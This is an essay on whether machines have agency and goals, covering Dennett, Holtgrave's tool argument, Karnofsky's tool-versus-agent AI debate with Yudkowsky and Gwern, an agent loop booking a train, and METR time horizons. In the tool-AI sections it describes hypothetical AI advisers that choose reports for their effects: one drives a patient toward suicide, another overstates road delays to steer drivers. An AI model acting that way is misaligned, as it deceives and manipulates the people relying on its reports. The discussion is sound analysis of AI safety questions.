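Dennett calls the thermostat about the simplest intentional system worth considering. He suggests we could grant it perhaps half a dozen beliefs, including one about whether the boiler is on, which McCarthy explicitly left out. Both are willing to attribute beliefs to a thermostat, but nothing in its behaviour settles their disagreement about which ones it has. This suggests that the beliefs add little to an explanation of what it does.

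His main reason is that the thermostat is only slightly connected to heat. An engineer could attach the same control mechanism to a float and a valve to regulate the water level in a tank, or to other parts to regulate the speed of a train. The mechanism's internal states are about temperature only because somebody connected it to a thermometer and a boiler.

Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat so that it can see people shivering, hear their complaints, and infer that a house in Winnipeg is probably cold in December. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and checks the draught-proofing. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a house. Eventually we can't think of any other setting in which it would work, and Dennett is then willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room, though there is no particular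 addition at which the beliefs begin.

Although a chess computer selects what to do in a far more advanced way than a thermostat, its connection with the world is hardly richer, since it only receives moves and gives out moves. If somebody invented a war game with different pieces but the same underlying rules, the program could play it just as well without any change.

### What a chess computer can do that a thermostat can't

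Both machines respond to the results of their actions. To get from the thermostat to a human planner, one has to add at least four further capacities:

1. A model of consequences. A chess program has one in the rules of chess, which let it try out moves in memory. The thermostat contains nothing from which it could work out that heating warms a room.
2. Alternative means. If one attack fails, the chess program may find another way to checkmate. If the boiler fails, the thermostat can't light a fire.
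3. Revision of the plan. The program searches again after an unexpected reply. McCarthy's heating system had no other plan to fall back on when the valve stuck.
4. Change of the goal itself. A father playing chess with his daughter may decide halfway through that he would rather let her win. An ordinary chess program can't decide this. The owner can turn a thermostat down to 17 °C, but then the change comes from the owner.

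The chess program therefore has the first three capacities within the game but lacks the fourth. This is enough to make it an agent within the game, in the sense of a system that chooses its actions by what they will bring about. Someone who finds this conclusion too generous probably thinks agency also requires the fourth capacity, or consciousness. Recent accounts of agency differ about how much to require.

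Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require the first two capacities. An agent, they say, must build a model of the world, use it to assess the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the best one. One of their examples is a choice between walking to campus and taking the bus. Getting wet counts for −10 and exercise for +5, so a walk in the rain is worth −5 and a dry walk +5. If the chance of rain is 0.8, the expected value of walking is

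$$(0.8 \times -5) + (0.2 \times 5) = -3$$

and the agent should take the bus if the bus does better than −3. A chess program makes a similar comparison, usually without the probabilities.

Adlam and colleagues take the agent's values as fixed, so they don't require the fourth capacity. They exclude the thermostat, but note that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in a standard AI textbook, count it as a "simple reflex agent", the lowest of several kinds. They also consider whether a system could do without a model by looking up the right action for every situation in a stored table. A simple thermostat more or less does this, since its table needs only a few entries. They argue that in a complicated environment the table would be impossibly large. This is a good argument against a complete table, but a system might still manage quite well with a large stock of partial rules.

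Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems into three classes. Class I systems react to their input and have no memory. Class II systems have internal states, so earlier inputs can affect their behaviour, but their rules stay the same. Class III systems have rules that change as a result of the system's own activity. They argue that only a Class III system could be an agent, though belonging to the class isn't sufficient.

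They want to exclude thermostats but have some trouble classifying them. They put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, an engineer's name for the same thing, in Class II. The thermostat described above belongs in Class II because it has a very small memory. At 20 °C, its heater may be on or off, depending on whether the temperature last reached 19 °C or 21 °C.

The condition also gives different results from the list of capacities. A chess program that always searches by the same rules apparently fails it, however far ahead it looks. A thermostat that gradually adjusted its own settings to how quickly the house warms up would apparently meet it, without comparing any alternatives. Kagan and colleagues can accept the second result, because they offer only a necessary condition. The first result is more awkward, unless one accepts that a machine can plan twenty moves ahead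 without meeting the minimum for agency.

The most demanding of the three accounts is the theory of AI assistants in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026). It requires five elements, each present at least in part: perception, intent, a way of weighing what matters at the moment, constraints on what the system may do, and feedback. On this view, feedback explains how behaviour stays on course towards a target, but not how one target comes to matter more than another. An assistant may receive an urgent warning from work, a health alert and several messages about a school event within a few minutes, and it has to judge which of them deserves an interruption. A thermostat never has to make such a judgement, because it has only one target.

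In this theory, feedback can revise the system's commitments as well as its actions, so the theory comes closest to requiring the fourth capacity. It is a proposal about what makes assistants useful, and Dias Ferreira reports no experiments. It seems too strict as a general definition, because a spider that only repaired its web would still select where to put the thread, even if it had no competing commitments to weigh.

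### Whether a machine's goals are only its maker's

Someone could accept that the chess computer looks ahead, compares moves and revises its plans, and still deny that winning is *its* goal. The programmers wanted a machine that wins, and the machine merely carries out what they wanted. Written out, the argument is:

1. A machine has a goal only because its makers or users gave it that goal.
2. If a thing has a goal only because someone else gave it, then the goal belongs to the giver and not to the thing.
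3. So a machine has no goals of its own.

Philosophers usually discuss whether a machine has goals as part of a wider question about meaning. The marks on a shopping list are about milk only because the person who wrote them was thinking about milk. Searle holds that any meaning we find in a computer comes from us in the same way, while our own thoughts have meaning in themselves. Philosophers call the first kind of meaning "derived intentionality" and the second "original intentionality", where intentionality is the property of being about something.

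Dennett attacked the view that an artefact's goals are only derived from ours, which he considered a persuasive theme but not really an argument. In his statement of it, an automated encyclopedia that answers typed questions seems to have no goals except the derived one of answering us correctly. A chess computer has the goal of beating its opponent, but that goal is also derived, and the computer is still our toy.

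#### The two-bitser

Dennett's first example is the coin tester in an American drinks machine, which he calls a "two-bitser" after the slang term for a quarter. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a certain state and accepts the coin. If it goes into the same state for a worthless metal disc, we say that it has made a mistake.

Suppose the owners ship the device to Panama. Some Panamanian quarter-balboas came from the same blanks as American quarters, and the device can't tell them apart. If a Panamanian drinks company chooses the device because it accepts quarter-balboas, then the state that used to mean "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", and an American quarter is now the fake, even though the device hasn't changed.

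Searle would agree so far. He would say that the device never really meant anything, and that only its users' purposes changed. Dennett claims that people are like this too. What our internal states mean depends on what natural selection, and later our surroundings, selected them for, and there may be no further fact to settle the doubtful cases.

The two-bitser supports the view that the meaning of an artefact's states can depend on how people use it. It is much less informative about goals, because the device only accepts or rejects each coin and doesn't pursue anything.

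#### The survival robot

Dennett's second example does concern goals. Suppose you want to see the year 2401, and the only way is to spend the next few centuries unconscious in a capsule. The capsule needs energy and protection, and you can't rely on your descendants to provide them. So you put it inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and look for fuel. You can't foresee everything the robot will face, so you design it to make its own plans, and perhaps to bargain with other robots protecting other sleepers.

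The robot will form subsidiary goals of its own, some of which may take a century to carry out. It may also go wrong from your point of view. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission for a different one while you are asleep and unable to object.

According to the argument from derived goals, the robot still has no goals except yours. Dennett replies that we are in the same situation. The biologist Richard Dawkins describes animals as "survival machines" that natural selection built for their genes. We want food, sex and safety because these desires helped our ancestors' genes to spread. If the robot's goals don't count because of where they came from, ours don't either.

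Natural selection gave us our goals but has no foresight or goals of its own. People often act against what would spread their genes, for example by using contraception, and nobody doubts that a couple who use it really want to avoid having a child.

#### How far the reply succeeds

A defender of the argument can reply that the robot has a designer who had the goal first, whereas genes have no goals. So nobody gave us our goals, and premise 2 doesn't apply to us. Dennett recognises that only the robot has a designer with foresight, but he doesn't think this makes our goals original.

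The defender's reply protects human goals, but it leaves premise 2 looking implausible, because people often get goals from someone who already had them. A woman whose parents raised her to run the family bakery may want very much to run it, and that goal is hers even though her parents had it first.

One could answer that she has made the goal her own, since she could have thought about it and become a dentist. This ability, the fourth capacity on the list above, is a reasonable requirement for some purposes, but it concerns what she can do now and no longer depends on who gave her the goal. An ordinary chess computer lacks it and Dennett's robot might have it, although both have makers.

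Recent accounts of agency differ on how much the source of a goal matters. Dias Ferreira says that a system can be autonomous even if its goals originally came from outside, and Adlam and colleagues don't ask where an agent's values came from. Kagan and colleagues are closer to the defenders of the argument, because they think that systems governed entirely by external rules show less genuine agency than systems whose internal workings let them choose.

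Premise 1 is also less secure than it looks. Suppose the owner of a thermostat puts a lamp just below it. The lamp keeps the air around the sensor at 20 °C, so the heater stays off while the rest of the room cools to 15 °C. The owner wants a warm room, but the thermostat maintains the temperature at its sensor, which normally matches the room's. If we assumed that the thermostat's goal was simply the owner's, we would predict its behaviour wrongly.

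Dennett's reply removes one reason for denying that machines could have goals, but it doesn't show that any existing machine has more than a thermostat or a chess computer does. His robot plans and bargains because he stipulates that it does. The reply also doesn't address Searle's main reason for denying that computers have minds. He thinks that brains produce minds through biological powers that a program doesn't reproduce. If he is right, the robot has no beliefs or desires, wherever its goals came from. It would still go looking for fuel, and anyone predicting its movements would have to take that into account.

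The philosopher Fred Dretske took a position between the two. He thought a machine couldn't have original intentionality when its engineers finished it, but might acquire some by learning from its surroundings. Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be mistaken, and that nothing marks where the first period ends. Dennett added that if learning can give a state its own meaning within one lifetime, natural selection should be able to do the same over many generations.

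A language model's learning period has a definite end, because developers stop training and fix the weights, though they sometimes start again later. But Dretske wanted functions that don't depend on anyone's purposes, and developers choose the texts, tasks and rewards used in training. The model is therefore partly like an animal that has learned from experience and partly like Dennett's two-bitser, a coin detector whose owners decide which coins count.

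## Whether AI only looks like an agent to people who cannot use it

David Holtgrave's *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025) takes roughly the view that machines can have goals, but that mentioning those goals explains nothing when a person is using the machine. Holtgrave teaches aesthetics and draws many of his examples from the arts.

One of them is a song that a fan had ChatGPT write in the style of the musician Nick Cave. Cave dismissed it as "replication as travesty" and added that algorithms don't feel. Holtgrave notices that critics like Cave describe ChatGPT as writing, which makes it sound like an agent, and then complain that it lacks a writer's inner life. He accepts that we can describe current AI systems as agents of some non-human kind, but he thinks anyone who does so must show why we need this description "if there is also a human agent involved".

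### The toaster, the robot-painter and the camera

Holtgrave's simplest case is a toaster that burns its user's hair. Whether the toaster was broken or she was trying to dry her hair with it, saying that it did what it wanted would be a bad explanation. Even when the toaster is used properly and works, we can say that it toasted the bread, but we lose nothing by saying that its owner did.

Holtgrave's main case is a painter who buys a robot that paints on her instructions. It draws single lines just as she wants them, but the more complex the picture, the more the result differs from what she had in mind. Over time she learns what to expect from the robot and how to give it more detailed, step-by-step commands. Two visitors to a gallery, who know only that a robot held the brush, tell her indignantly that she didn't really make the painting. She replies that she made it with the robot, as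 she might have made it with a pencil. Holtgrave thinks the visitors would have to agree with her if they knew the robot as well as she does. They would then treat any flaw in the painting as her mistake in using the robot.

One could object that AI systems are too opaque for anyone to know one that well. Holtgrave answers that researchers may yet learn to explain how they work, and that users don't need to wait for this, just as a photographer can learn by experiment what a camera will do without knowing the physics inside it. Unlike a camera, an AI system often responds differently to the same input, but Holtgrave doesn't think this randomness introduces a second agent. Someone who throws dice can intend to get a result by chance, and the Dadaists deliberately used chance to make art.

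Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. When a person uses an AI system, we can describe both as agents, although the system is an agent only in a weaker sense.
2. We should call the system an agent only if this explains something that the person's own agency doesn't.
3. If the output matches her intention, her agency explains it.
4. If the output doesn't match her intention, the explanation is that she lacks practical knowledge of the system, or that she left something to chance.
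5. People can gain enough practical knowledge of AI systems to use them as they intend.
6. So when a person is using an AI system, we have no good reason to call it an agent.

Premises 3 and 4 together cover every possible output, so nothing a system did for a user could count as evidence that it was an agent. Holtgrave says in a note that much of his argument would also apply to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, because it concerns when we should attribute agency, not what agency is. This should make us suspicious, since the argument would apply even to Dennett's imaginary robot, which makes its own plans for centuries, as long as we counted its sleeping owner as its user.

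### AI among other tools

Holtgrave also gives a positive reason for calling AI a tool. He draws on Heidegger's idea that a hammer is a tool only in a context of nails, boards and building work. In medicine, AI is used to make diagnoses, which are used to choose treatments. In art, it may be used to combine styles, which may inspire new ones. Holtgrave thinks that if AI doesn't look like a tool to us, it is because we are examining it apart from the work people use it for. In his view, the complexity of its internal processes makes no difference to whether it is a tool.

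Holtgrave is right about this, but for the same reason, a thing's place among other tools can't show that it is *merely* a tool. He recognises the problem himself, giving the example of a labourer on a building site, who has a place among the cranes and cement mixers and is also an agent. His case against calling AI an agent therefore depends on the six-step argument.

### The labourer on the building site

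Holtgrave doesn't want the argument to apply to the labourer. If the building fails, he says, the managers' lack of practical knowledge is an implausible explanation. But if a non-human tool produces something its user didn't intend, we would call it an agent only because we don't know how to use it.

The difference isn't so clear in practice. If a foreman assigns a roof to a bricklayer who has never built one, the foreman's ignorance of how to use his workers explains much of what goes wrong. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* describes an experiment in which participants judged who was responsible for an agent's wrongdoing. They held a human worker's employer and supervisor more responsible when the worker had acted under supervision, and they held the supervisor of a supervised AI system more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. These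 were judgements about blame, and the person who deserves blame for a failure isn't always the best explanation of it.

Suppose instead that a roofer leaves out half the nails because he wants to get home early. A foreman who knew him better would have checked the roof. The foreman's ignorance explains why nobody caught the problem, but the roofer's wish to get home still explains why the nails are missing.

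One possible justification for treating the labourer differently is Heidegger's view, which Holtgrave mentions in a note, that human beings have a different kind of being from objects. Even if that is true, it doesn't help with animals, such as the drug-sniffing dogs mentioned in Köhler's *Instrumental Robots* (2020). Suppose a sniffer dog ignores a suitcase of cocaine because there is a ham sandwich in the next one. A more experienced handler might have fed the dog first. Holtgrave's rule covers any non-human agency, so it implies that we call the dog an agent only because its handler lacked practical knowledge, even though the knowledge the handler lacked was that the dog wanted the sandwich.

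Holtgrave's best reply is probably that the labourer is an agent in the full human sense, which he associates with intentionality, autonomy and responsibility. The labourer and the manager are then like two painters working on one canvas, and we can't leave either out, whereas an AI system is at most a weaker kind of agent.

This is a good reason to treat the labourer differently when we give out credit and blame, because he can answer for the missing nails and an AI system can't. But it doesn't explain why the presence of a stronger agent should cancel the agency of a weaker one. In Köhler's example, an adult gets a child to help rob a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work. We hold the adult responsible, but the child has goals too, some of which didn't come from the adult. If the child ran out by the wrong door, we might need to know those goals to understand why.

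The example comes from Sven Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). Nyholm thinks we can sensibly describe self-driving cars and military robots as agents that act under human supervision and authority. Köhler and Nyholm disagree about whether people and such machines really act together, but both hold people responsible without denying that the machines are agents. Holtgrave could therefore keep the painter's claim to her painting without denying that her robot is an agent.

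### An employee whose manager can predict her

The painter's knowledge of her robot is supposed to remove any need to call it an agent. But a manager who has worked with the same accountant for thirty years may be able to predict everything she will do, and it would be very strange if the accountant had stopped being an agent as the manager got to know her.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that we rely on people much as we rely on things. A manufacturer counts on his servants' labour as much as on his tools, and would be equally surprised if either let him down. A prisoner planning his escape sees that the gaoler is as much an obstacle as the walls, and would rather try to break through the walls than change the gaoler's mind. Hume thought this regularity was compatible with liberty, which he defined as the power to act or not act according to what one wills. On this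 view, the accountant acts freely however well her manager can predict what she will do.

Hume also compares a peasant, who can say only that a watch doesn't usually go right, with a watchmaker, who finds the speck of dust that stopped it. Holtgrave expects this kind of progress with AI, as better knowledge replaces a vague impression with a mechanism. But Hume applies the same reasoning to people. When a usually obliging man gives a rude answer, someone who knows him well may realise that he has toothache or hasn't had his dinner. The man still gave the rude answer, even though we can explain why.

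Most people seem to think that someone can act freely even if another party can predict the action. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono, 2024) reviews an experiment in which students read about a supercomputer that could predict the future perfectly. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall was born, it predicted that he would rob a bank, and he did. 83% of the students thought he deserved blame, and a majority said he had acted of his own free will. Most of them considered the supercomputer impossible, so the researchers had asked them to imagine it anyway.

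People's answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In another study that Inarimori and colleagues describe, 86% of participants who got an abstract question said that nobody could be fully morally responsible in a universe where earlier events completely cause everything. But that question was about causes, not prediction, and full moral responsibility requires much more than agency.

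Holtgrave could reply that practical knowledge is different from prediction. The manager predicts what the accountant will do by knowing what she wants and believes, so her agency is already part of his explanation. The painter only needs to know which commands produce which brushstrokes, and can know this without attributing any wants to the robot.

I think this would be his best answer, but it makes the argument depend on what the painter knows. If she knows that the word "bold" gets her a thicker line, her knowledge is like the photographer's. But suppose she knows that when the blue paint runs out, the robot will look for another tube, and if there isn't one, it will mix the nearest shade it can. Part of her skill with the robot is then knowing what it adjusts its behaviour to achieve. That knowledge would be a reason to call the robot an agent, and the visitors would miss this reason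 because they don't know how the robot behaves.

Köhler, following the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, requires that an agent represent how things are, have states specifying how things should be, and be able to act suitably when the two don't match. He thinks that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play the board game Go, probably meets these conditions. One can object that they are too easy to meet, but they don't depend on what the user knows, so whether a program meets them doesn't change when its user gets better at using it.

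### Skilled prompting and unexpected steps

The argument works well for image generation that a person directs step by step. An illustrator might ask for a harbour at dusk, change the wording because the boats are too modern, pick one picture out of ten and repaint the sky herself. Arielli's *On Vector Agency* describes creative control as a spectrum that runs from prompting through selection and editing to adjusting the model itself. At the more controlled end, artists use programs such as ComfyUI to connect many components and set each one's parameters. Bruno and Mazali (2026) argue in *Nodal Prompting* that designing this system becomes the real act of authorship. When such an artist gets a picture she didn't want, asking which setting she got wrong is usually more helpful than asking what the software was trying to do.

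An experiment also found evidence that users gain the kind of skill Holtgrave describes. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) gave 1,893 people at least ten attempts to reproduce a target image. Some used the image generator DALL-E 2 and others its successor, DALL-E 3, which produced closer matches on average. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, the matches improved by only about half as much. The other half of the improvement came from DALL-E 3's users adapting their prompts, which they learned to do by trial and error in under half an hour, much as the photographer learns to use a camera.

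But the experiment also shows that a gap between intention and output can have causes other than users' lack of skill, although none of the gaps it found is evidence of agency. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 gave no significant benefit on DALL-E 2, so better prompting couldn't make up for the weaker model's limits. In a third group, a language model rewrote people's prompts without their knowledge, often adding details or changing the meaning. This removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2.

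Holtgrave can answer that practical knowledge includes knowing what a tool can't do and what has been added to it. This saves premise 4, but only if anything that surprises a user counts as evidence that the user lacks practical knowledge. By that standard, the roofer's missing nails also show that the foreman lacked practical knowledge.

Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig, in *Disembodied creativity in generative AI*, raise a different difficulty for premise 5. They argue that nobody can fully put an expert's know-how into instructions, so even a very skilled artist can't get all of it into a prompt. Holtgrave can reasonably reply that he requires only sufficient knowledge, not perfect knowledge. The illustrator can also use her know-how to reject a bad picture, even if she couldn't have described the good one in advance.

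His argument works less well for systems that find steps their users never considered. Suppose a woman asks a language model agent to repair a program that fails a test. The system reads the error message, traces the failure to a recent change in software the program relies on, and restores the earlier version of that software, which she had never heard of. Her skill explains why she gave clear instructions and checked the result, but it doesn't explain why the system restored the earlier version instead of, for example, deleting the test. Her skill also doesn't show whether the system chose this step for its effect or only followed a learned pattern, because she could have given the same instructions in either case.

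Holtgrave could point out that ordinary tools also produce things their users never thought of. A calculator displays digits its user couldn't have guessed, and that doesn't make it an agent. He would be right, so surprise alone is no evidence of agency. He could add that "she repaired the program" is a good description, just as "the painter toasted the bread" is.

It describes well who got the program repaired, but someone might also want to know why the repair took the form it did. Chance won't always explain this. If a player's dice showed a six whenever she needed a six and a two whenever she needed a two, her decision to leave the result to chance wouldn't explain the pattern, and she would want to look inside the dice. Chess programs are a real example. Köhler notes that the best ones play moves no human can predict, although people are still responsible for choosing to use them. An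 experienced user knows that her program will probably win, but to explain why it gave up a bishop on the twentieth move, she has to mention the position it was aiming for.

Holtgrave allows that it may help to think of AI as an agent "when it is interacting with other kinds of computer stuff". A language model agent that opens files, edits them and runs tests does this at almost every step, often while its user is busy with something else.

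## How systems that advise differ from systems that act

A phone and a self-driving car can both work out the quickest route to the airport, perhaps with the same software. The phone shows the route to its owner, who does the driving, while the car drives itself. Since the early 2010s, writers on AI safety have argued about whether this difference is what separates a tool from an agent, and whether very capable AI could work like the phone.

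### Karnofsky's two procedures

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected advanced AI to pursue goals and wanted to make those goals safe. He thought the institute had neglected the possibility of an AI that pursues no goals. In a passage that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he uses "tool" narrowly, to mean software that only offers advice, which people now call "tool AI".

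His example is Google Maps, by which he means the whole software package, including the map on the screen. As he understands it, the program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes it can change the settings and get another. In general, a tool follows this procedure:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D.
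2. Summarise the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions would score well.

An agent does the same calculation and then acts on it:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise P, given D.
2. Carry out A.

Suppose the goal is to reach the airport early, and a program estimates 50 minutes by motorway, 58 through the town and 65 by the coast road. A tool lists all three routes, and the driver may still take the coast road for the view, whereas an agent sets off down the motorway because it is the fastest.

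If programmers can separate a system's calculation from what it does with the result, they can choose whether it reports the result or acts on it. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all existing software. IBM's Watson spoke its answers when it competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its best candidates with their scores. He concluded that tools should be "our default picture" of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people.

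Karnofsky also expected tools to be far safer. A tool might misunderstand a question, but it would have no reason to trick anyone, because its procedure does not include bringing about a high value of P. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting some. He distinguished a tool from an "oracle", an AI that has goals and that people confine and question.

His argument is another analogy, but a much better one than the comparison with a hammer. Google Maps displays its results in a fixed way, which helps explain why it doesn't deceive drivers. It is less clear that a much more capable system would also display its results in a fixed way.

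### Yudkowsky's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He accepted that an AI that only gives advice might turn out to be the best design, but denied that it would be simple or obviously safe. An adviser and an agent would need much the same internal parts: a model of the world, an understanding of what the user wants, and a way of finding good plans.

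Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome and keeps the best. Yudkowsky replied that hard problems have too many possible actions for this. With a Rubik's Cube, anyone can calculate exactly what a series of moves will do. Yet it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. A planner for messier problems would have to stop at a fairly good plan, and which plan it found would depend on how it searched as well as on how it ranked outcomes.

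The display step is also harder than it looks. If someone asks a chess computer why she should move her pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of continuations. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, people may be unable to check the claim. The program could look for explanations that people will understand and act on successfully, but then it has to predict how they will react.

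Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show what could go wrong. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program predicts that he will kill himself if it says he will certainly die of the disease soon. It tells him this because his suicide would get rid of the disease at no cost.

This is Yudkowsky's best argument, because a program that chooses its report based on the report's expected effects is following Karnofsky's procedure for agents, with the report as action A. Karnofsky could insist that the display stay fixed, as it does in Google Maps. A fixed display works for routes, which drivers can judge for themselves, but the cancer researchers would have to take their sequence on trust.

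Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that most software displays suggestions by default and leaves the action to the user. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice software that shows them things, so they overestimate how much software works that way. Yudkowsky was right that people build a lot of software that acts on its own. His objection doesn't refute Karnofsky's weaker claim that most of this software *could* display a suggestion and wait, but hardly anyone wants to approve adjustments to a car's fuel mixture.

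### Gwern's case for agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will displace tool AI even if tool AI is safer. He uses "want" to mean that users will have reasons to give tool AI more freedom to act, not that the software has desires.

One reason is speed. Suppose software accounts for a share $p$ of the time a process takes, and engineers make the software $s$ times faster. According to Amdahl's law, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

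$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If a person's approval takes up half the time of each trade, even infinitely fast software can't make trading more than twice as fast, but a competitor who doesn't require approval doesn't have that limit.

People may also stop adding anything useful to a system's advice. In "advanced chess", where players may consult computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, players let several programs suggest moves and picked among them. By around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. Advice is also often only a substitute for what people want. For example, a traveller would usually rather be at her destination than have excellent directions to it.

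Gwern also argues, more ambitiously, that agents will be more intelligent than tool AIs. An agent can always restrict itself to giving answers, so it should do at least as well as a tool AI as long as it can learn when acting doesn't help. Acting can also improve what a system learns. For example, researchers who adjust a medical trial as results come in can stop it early or assign more patients to the comparison that is still unclear, and so learn more from the same number of patients.

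Gwern counts a great deal as action, including a network's "attention", which concentrates its computation on some parts of an input, such as the blurred corner of a photograph. This selection is useful, but a network could do it without trying to change anything outside itself. Gwern's argument therefore gives good reasons to expect that capable systems will choose what to compute and which data to use, but weaker reasons to expect that the best predictor of the weather, for example, must pursue goals in the world.

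### Why acting and having a goal are different

Karnofsky's procedures differ in whether the system carries out its plan, but a system can do either one without the other, planning or acting. A thermostat switches the heating on and off without planning. A route planner doesn't drive the car, but it does search for means to an end. If the police close the motorway, for example, it finds a route through the town.

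In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree: affordances (what a system is able to do), goal-directedness, and intelligence. Preventing a system from carrying out its plans reduces its affordances but doesn't necessarily affect its goals, just as a prisoner in solitary confinement can do very little but may still want to get out.

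Displaying text is also a way of acting. Suppose one program shows every driver the quickest route, while a second has the task of getting the whole city home as early as possible. The second program overstates the delays on the ring road because it predicts that fewer drivers will then take it. Neither program controls the cars, but the second chooses its messages for their predicted effects, so it is an agent, and drivers can't trust what it tells them.

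A safe adviser of the kind Karnofsky wanted must not carry out its plans or choose its reports for their effects. Programmers can ensure both when they write every step themselves, but in a language model, nobody wrote separate steps for calculating and reporting. A company can refuse to connect the model to other systems, but this doesn't show whether something in the network selects words for their effects on the reader.

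### Booking a train

Suppose a woman asks a language model agent for the cheapest train from York to London that arrives before noon on Friday. The software around the model gives it her request and a list of permitted actions: search the timetable, reserve a seat, pay, or send her a message. Each call to the model produces one step.

1. The model receives the request and the list, and writes a command to search for Friday's trains. The software runs the search and adds the results to the text. One train costs £48, another £64 and a third £92.
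2. The model receives the longer text and writes a command to reserve a seat on the £48 train. The railway's computer replies that the cheap seats have sold out, and the software adds this reply.
3. The model now writes a command to reserve a seat on the £64 train. The reservation succeeds, and the software adds a reference number.
4. The model writes a command to pay. The software has a rule that payments need approval, so it first asks the woman, who taps "yes". It then pays and adds the receipt.
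5. The model writes her a message with the details of her journey and no further command, so the loop ends.

The model's weights stay the same throughout. In a basic loop of this kind, all that connects one call with the next is the growing text. If $h_t$ is the text before call $t$, $a_t$ the command that the model writes and $o_t$ the result that the software adds, then

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)$$

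Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the learned rule that maps the model's inputs to its actions, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The symbol $\sim$ means the software samples the command from the probabilities the model gives.

The loop lets the system act and respond to results. Without it, the woman would have discovered for herself that the £48 seats were gone. But judging whether the system chose the £64 train in order to get her to London requires measures of goal-directedness and experiments.

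### Where the agent begins and ends

The model, the model with its loop, or both together with the woman could count as the agent that booked the train.

By itself, the model can't detect that the seats have sold out, and it retains nothing between calls. But it does nearly all the selecting. The booking might well fail with a much weaker model in the same loop, whereas rewriting the loop in another programming language would make no noticeable difference.

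The model and loop together are the smallest system here that adjusts its behaviour to the results of its own actions. This makes them the most natural candidate for agency, just as the body, rather than the heart, regulates blood pressure.

The case for including the woman is better than it may seem. If she has only a chatbot, she pastes in the timetable, tries to reserve the seat it recommends, reports that the seat has gone, and tries the next one. The steps, their order and the model's part in them are the same as in the automatic version. By Karnofsky's standard the chatbot is a tool and the automatic version is an agent, although they differ only in who carries out the commands. She can refuse a bad suggestion, which is a real advantage, but it shrinks if she gets used to accepting whatever the chatbot proposes.

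Gwern uses Google Maps to argue that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment. Karnofsky counts the display as part of the system and the driver as outside it, but the program's advice matters only because people follow it. When enough of them do, they change the traffic, and the routes that are quickest for each driver can make everyone's journey slower.

He is probably right, but some boundaries are better than others for a given purpose. An investigator who wants to know why the system could spend £64 should look at the permissions in the loop. If she wants to know whether anything selected the steps for their effects, she has to study the model, because the loop only passes messages. If she wants to predict how crowded the £64 train will be, she may need to draw the boundary widely enough to include thousands of travellers who take the same advice.

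### How the 2012 prediction has fared

Karnofsky's picture seemed fairly accurate when chatbots first became popular, since they mostly answered questions and left it to users to act on the answers. Then companies began running the same models in loops. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that "the world is demanding and building" agents with goals.

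The research organisation METR has measured how capable these agents are. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then has AI systems attempt them and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the time a person needs, the curve has roughly the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half, so METR calls $h$ the system's 50% time horizon. It refers to the time a person would take, and the AI system may be much faster.

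In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of about three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which hardly affects the overall trend. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

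These figures count against the assumption that companies would build tool AI by default. A system that can manage only a few minutes' work is of little use without somebody directing it, but the owner of one that can often do two days' work has an obvious reason to let it keep working on its own. Gwern's economic argument predicted roughly this.

However, the horizons measure ability, not whether a system has goals. A stray cat pursues goals but would score zero on METR's tasks. A system with a long horizon might still be relying on many learned routines.

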